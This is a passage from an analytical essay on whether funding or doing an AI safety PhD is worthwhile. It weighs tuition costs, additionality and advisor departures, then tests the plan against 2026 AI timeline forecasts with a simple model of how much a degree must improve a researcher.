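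Universities pay part of a grant-funded student's tuition. MIT covered 55%, about $34,000 a year, and Northeastern University's *Tuition on Sponsored Awards* (2025) charges grants half of tuition, or $15,750. These subsidies make students cheaper for funders, but each extra student can cost the university money. MIT's *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy FAQ* (2026) reports that the university cut central funding for its subsidy by 4%, citing federal cuts and a higher tax on its investment returns. A department under such pressure might refuse extra students even when a funder offers to pay for them.

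These totals also assume that every dollar goes to students who would otherwise have had no funding. The table starts from the MIT price and relaxes that. Only the first row rests on a published price, and the other shares are guesses:

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| All $20 million goes to students | 45 PhDs |
| Only half of the money does | 23 PhDs |
| Half of those students would have found funding anyway | 11 additional PhDs |
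| A third of the additional graduates become safety mentors | 4 additional mentors |

On these assumptions, an additional mentor costs about $5 million. If only one in ten of the additional graduates became a safety mentor, rather than one in three, the cost would be nearly $18 million. Both figures overstate the cost of training a mentor because they count the whole grant, which also pays for several years of research by all the students and staff. For the NSF programme, though, one in ten may be the more accurate rate, since so few of its projects concerned the systems that most AI safety researchers study.

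Additionality, the share of funded students who would not otherwise have had funding, matters much more than the price of a student. Paying UAB's price instead of MIT's would increase the number of PhDs by about three quarters, while raising additionality from 10% to 90% would increase the number of additional mentors ninefold. A funder should therefore spend more effort finding out what a professor would do without the grant than looking for cheap universities.

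### Relabelled work, departures and students who already had funding

Professors can describe their old research as safety research to win a grant. NSF tried to prevent this by rejecting proposals that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better ordinary performance, such as higher accuracy. Such a rule catches crude relabelling, but it doesn't help when applicants sincerely mean something else by "safety", as control theorists often do. Open Philanthropy was more specific in its 2025 request, where it listed 21 research areas, marked the ones it most wanted, and described the two scenarios that worried it. Funders could also ask applicants which experiments they would run only with the grant, and have a safety researcher compare the answer with the applicants' recent papers. Too narrow a list would put off professors who need some room to approach safety from their own field,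 so a funder could define the problem strictly and let applicants choose the method.

Professors may also leave for companies. If one in 20 left each year, 23% of new students would lose their advisor within five years. The professor may still train people at the company, so the field doesn't necessarily lose a mentor, but the students need a new supervisor. Funders can reduce the harm by requiring a second advisor from the start and letting students keep their funding if their advisor leaves. They can also favour centres with several safety professors, like CHAI, where another professor could supervise the students. Grants should last as long as the degree. At MIT's price, an $800,000 award could pay for three students for three years, but each would then have about two years left to fund.

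A grant that supports students who would have found funding anyway is wasted, but the waste is hard to notice because the students do good work. Before paying, a funder should ask how many safety students the professor has now, who pays for them, and how many more would start next year anyway. It can then pay only for students beyond those who would start without the grant. Recent federal cuts make it more plausible that a professor has no other money, but funders should still check.

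Funders can also test their own predictions. When Open Philanthropy launched CHAI, it recorded a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. Funders could make a similar forecast of how many more safety students a professor will have, which would be easy to check later. Fellowship funders could also track applicants who narrowly missed out. The fellowship added little if most of them finished PhDs on the same safety topics with other funding, but it probably added a lot if many changed topic or gave up research.

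## Testing the plan against short timelines

Someone who applies for a five-year PhD in December 2026 would start in autumn 2027 and graduate around 2032. If transformative AI arrives before then, the training may come too late to be useful. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* suggests that people who mainly want the degree for its skills or credibility do direct work instead.

Gleave and colleagues partly agree. They find the route to becoming a research lead unattractive for anyone who expects transformative AI within five years. They find it much more attractive if ten years remain, because a graduate would still have about five years to work as a lead.

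### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters disagree by decades about how much time is left. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, contains some of the shortest forecasts. Jack Clark of Anthropic expected slightly more time in *Automating AI Research* (2026). The AI experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected far more.

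| Forecast | Event | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI | Probably during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down |
| The same | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its own successor with no human involved | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
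| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AI beats a top-tenth professional at 90% of the tasks in every desk job, for at most five times the cost | 80% before 2100. If it happens, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 |

The events differ, which partly explains the gap. AI could take over AI research well before it could do every desk job. The first event matters most to a PhD applicant, because the degree prepares people for research.

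The November forecast relies heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers perhaps ten times faster, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI has not multiplied in the same way. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

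Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) also points out that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

The same forecasters have also changed their minds often. In December 2025, *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his own median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change in August, but three months later the whole group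 expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. Anyone who relied on these forecasts to decide whether to do a five-year degree could have reversed the decision within a year.

The experts' long forecasts deserve some skepticism too. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared past forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Underestimating one benchmark doesn't show that a forecast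 for 2050 is decades too late, but it is a reason to expect an earlier date.

### Lawsen's calculation

*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) uses a public forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The forecast had a median of July 2027, but it also gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, about six years away at the time. It gave a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived. Excluding that 9% raises the chance of arrival after January 2029 to 41/91, or 45%.

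If work done after AGI is worthless, someone who delays a career by six years keeps 45% of its value. The delay is worthwhile if it makes the person's work more than about 2.2 times as valuable.

Lawsen, who gave career advice at 80,000 Hours, thought even this was too pessimistic about PhDs. Students do research during the degree, and people who skip it also spend their first years learning. AGI forecasts are so unreliable that the range of plausible dates should be wider still. Lawsen concluded that a person's fit with a particular PhD matters much more than timelines, but also thought it a mistake to start a PhD without first checking whether one could go straight into the work.

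In the comments, Todd objected that the calculation gives a year of work the same value whenever it happens. He thought the safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year, and that if timelines were short it would still be growing by 10–20% a year when the danger arrived. A year of community building would then be 10–20% more valuable if done one year earlier. Research also has steps that must be done in order, so 100 people working for one year achieve far less than ten people working for ten years.

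Todd also argued that people can have more influence if AI arrives soon, so they should act as if short timelines were more likely than they are. If short, medium and long timelines seemed equally likely, it might be best to put 70% of the effort into the short ones. Another commenter, Tristan Cook, argued that since forecast timelines had shortened, fewer people should probably do PhDs, and those who still do them should be the people the degree suits best.

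Lawsen answered that the calculation also left out things that favour a PhD. Work after AGI probably keeps some value, and researchers working shortly before it will better understand what they are dealing with. Research leads may become more useful as juniors join the field and need direction. A PhD also mostly replaces the most junior years of a career, so less is lost than if it replaced the same number of experienced years. Todd accepted that some work could become more valuable closer to AGI.

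Todd's growth argument is most convincing for community building, where early recruits bring in later ones. It applies less clearly to research leads, who need juniors to lead. The argument about serial steps is harder to answer, because no number of graduates in 2032 can make up for not having finished an experiment that was needed in 2028.

### How much better a PhD has to make a researcher

A simple model shows how much depends on timelines. It assumes that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and a 50% chance of arriving within M years. It could come next year even if M is ten. A commenter on the post by Gleave and colleagues warned that people often miss this and hear "probably within ten years" as "in about ten years".

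The chance that transformative AI has still not arrived at the end of a PhD lasting n years is

S = 2^(−n/M)

In this model, S is also the share of a person's expected working time before transformative AI that falls after the degree. Let a year of direct work be worth 1, a year of work during the PhD a, and a year of work after it m. Direct work then has a total value of 1, and the PhD route has a value of a(1 − S) + mS. The PhD wins if

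m > (1 − a(1 − S)) / S

For a five-year PhD, a graduate's work must be worth at least this many times as much as direct work:

| Median arrival (M) | PhD work is worth nothing (a = 0) | PhD work is worth half as much as direct work (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 years | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Clark's forecast corresponds to a median of about two years. For someone who expects AI to replace researchers during 2027, M is at most one, and the thresholds rise to at least 32 and 16.5. A PhD is unlikely to make anyone that much better. With a median of 20 years, the required improvement is less than 20%, even if the work done during the PhD is worthless.

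Another commenter on the same post guessed that a PhD might triple the quality of someone's research, since a few researchers produce much of the most valuable work. If that is right and a is 0.5, a PhD is the better choice whenever the median is longer than about 2.2 years.

Most applicants are unsure which forecast to believe. Suppose an applicant gives even odds to a median of two years and a median of 20, with a = 0.5. If every year of work counts equally, the threshold is only 1.1, because most of the expected working years come in the long case. If the two cases count equally despite their different lengths, the threshold is 1.5. Giving the short case 70% of the weight, loosely following Todd's example, raises it to 1.8. All three are well below the 3.3 needed by someone who is sure of the two-year median. Short timelines therefore rule out a PhD mainly for people who are confident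 in them.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Learning on the job.** If five years of direct work would make someone 1.5 times as productive, then with M at 5 and a at 0.5 the graduate has to reach 2.0 instead of 1.5. That is a third better than a colleague who skipped the degree.
- **The value of early work.** If doing work a year earlier makes it worth 15% more, the middle of Todd's range, the same threshold rises from 1.5 to 2.5.
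- **Work after arrival.** People may still need to check AI systems' research or decide what they should work on. The more this work is worth, the lower the threshold.

Applicants can also lower the threshold themselves. Choosing a three-year degree, if they qualify for one, cuts it from 3.3 to 1.9 with a two-year median and a = 0.5. Doing useful safety research from the first year raises a, and if that research is worth as much as direct work, any improvement justifies the degree. An advisor who already works on safety is therefore especially valuable to students with short timelines. American programmes are at a disadvantage because students often spend much of the first year or two taking classes.

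### Leaving a PhD early

A student who concludes that time is running out can leave, and Lawsen notes that leaving a PhD is easier than starting one. If a year of the PhD is worth half a year of direct work (a = 0.5), someone who leaves after two years has lost the equivalent of one year of direct work but has learned something.

But leaving only helps if the warning comes early enough. A student whose timelines shorten because AGI has just arrived can no longer do anything about it, while someone who learns that timelines are long still has time to change plans. Lawsen saw this as a reason to lean towards acting as if timelines were short.

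Students should therefore decide in advance what would make them leave, such as an offer to lead safety work elsewhere or strong evidence that companies no longer need human researchers. People applying in December 2026 can reconsider before the degree starts in autumn 2027. By then they should know more about whether the speed-up at Anthropic has continued.

### What a grant can achieve in time

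A funder gets some benefits much sooner than others. If students start a year after a grant, their research can begin to help almost at once, but they will not be ready to mentor for another five years. The table uses the same model to give the chance that each benefit arrives before transformative AI. It assumes that a postdoc takes two years to become a mentor.

| Result | Years after the grant | M = 2 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
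|---|---|---|---|---|
| New students or postdocs start research | 1 | 71% | 87% | 93% |
| Postdocs are ready to mentor | 3 | 35% | 66% | 81% |
| PhD graduates are ready to mentor | 6 | 13% | 44% | 66% |
| Those graduates' own PhD students finish | 11 | 2% | 22% | 47% |

Short timelines most weaken the argument that graduates will train more researchers, who will train others in turn. The earlier illustrative cost of $5 million per additional mentor rises to about $11 million per mentor who is ready in time with a five-year median timeline, and to $40 million with a two-year median. A funder who expects AI soon should therefore judge a grant almost entirely by the research students would do in their first two years and by whether the professor would change topic now.

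Postdocs are a better choice on short timelines because they already know how to do research and mainly need to learn which problems matter for safety. One commenter on the post by Gleave and colleagues suggested recruiting more people who already have PhDs, which avoids most of the wait. The supply of suitable people limits this option, and those with good offers from companies may be expensive to hire.

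Fellowships also train researchers quickly. Someone who starts at MATS in January 2027 and gets a year's extension would finish around April 2028, when a new PhD student would still be in their first year. But fellowships mostly depend on the field's safety mentors, who are scarce.

A funder can also split its money between short and long timelines, which a junior researcher with one career cannot do. It could pay for fellowships and postdocs as long as good mentors are available, and spend the rest on professors in case there is more time. The less likely the funder thinks it is that the world has ten years, the smaller the share for professors should be.

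### Which skills will still matter

Automation could make some of a PhD's training obsolete before transformative AI arrives. The employers whom MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and expected research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to matter more. Experienced engineers already got more out of AI tools because they noticed badly designed code that juniors often accepted. MATS Research has not formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report was, so these predictions have no measured track record.

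Evidence from AI companies supports the part about technical work. Clark describes a test in which Anthropic's models try to make a small training program run faster. In May 2025 the best model made it 2.9 times as fast, and by April 2026 another had made it 52 times as fast. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. A student who mainly learns to run experiments would be preparing for jobs that may be rare by 2032.

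AI does less well where research needs taste. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

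This advantage may not last until 2032 either. The best model in November, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 82% against Epoch's standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published less than a month earlier, reported that the leaders in the previous round scored 65%. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, had earlier tried to automate his own job. The AI failed every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

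Automation could also help people develop taste faster. If AI agents cut the time an experiment takes from six months to one, a student could finish about 60 projects instead of 10 in five years. By the earlier rough calculation, those results would contain about twice as much information as 250 judgements from a mentor who is right 70% of the time. Future leads might then need less than five years of training and less of a mentor's time. Faster experiments would help people outside universities too, so a PhD would lose some of its advantage. Students without enough computing power to run the extra experiments would gain less.

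AI might eventually do some of the mentoring too, but at present it would be an unreliable judge of a student's ideas, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Before then, senior researchers may take on fewer juniors if they can give routine work to AI. That would ease the shortage of mentors, but the field would also train fewer future leads.

One experiment hints at what work may be left for people. Clark reports that an Anthropic researcher gave a team of AI agents a direction to explore in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to judge. The agents found methods that beat a human-designed baseline, but only at small scale, and the result did not carry over to a production model. The researcher's main contribution was choosing the direction, which is a research lead's job.

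Students starting in 2027 should therefore get as much practice as they can at choosing problems and checking what AI systems produce. But they should still run some experiments themselves. Gleave and colleagues warn that people who try to supply only ideas rarely succeed in a technical field, because researchers learn what works by trying it.
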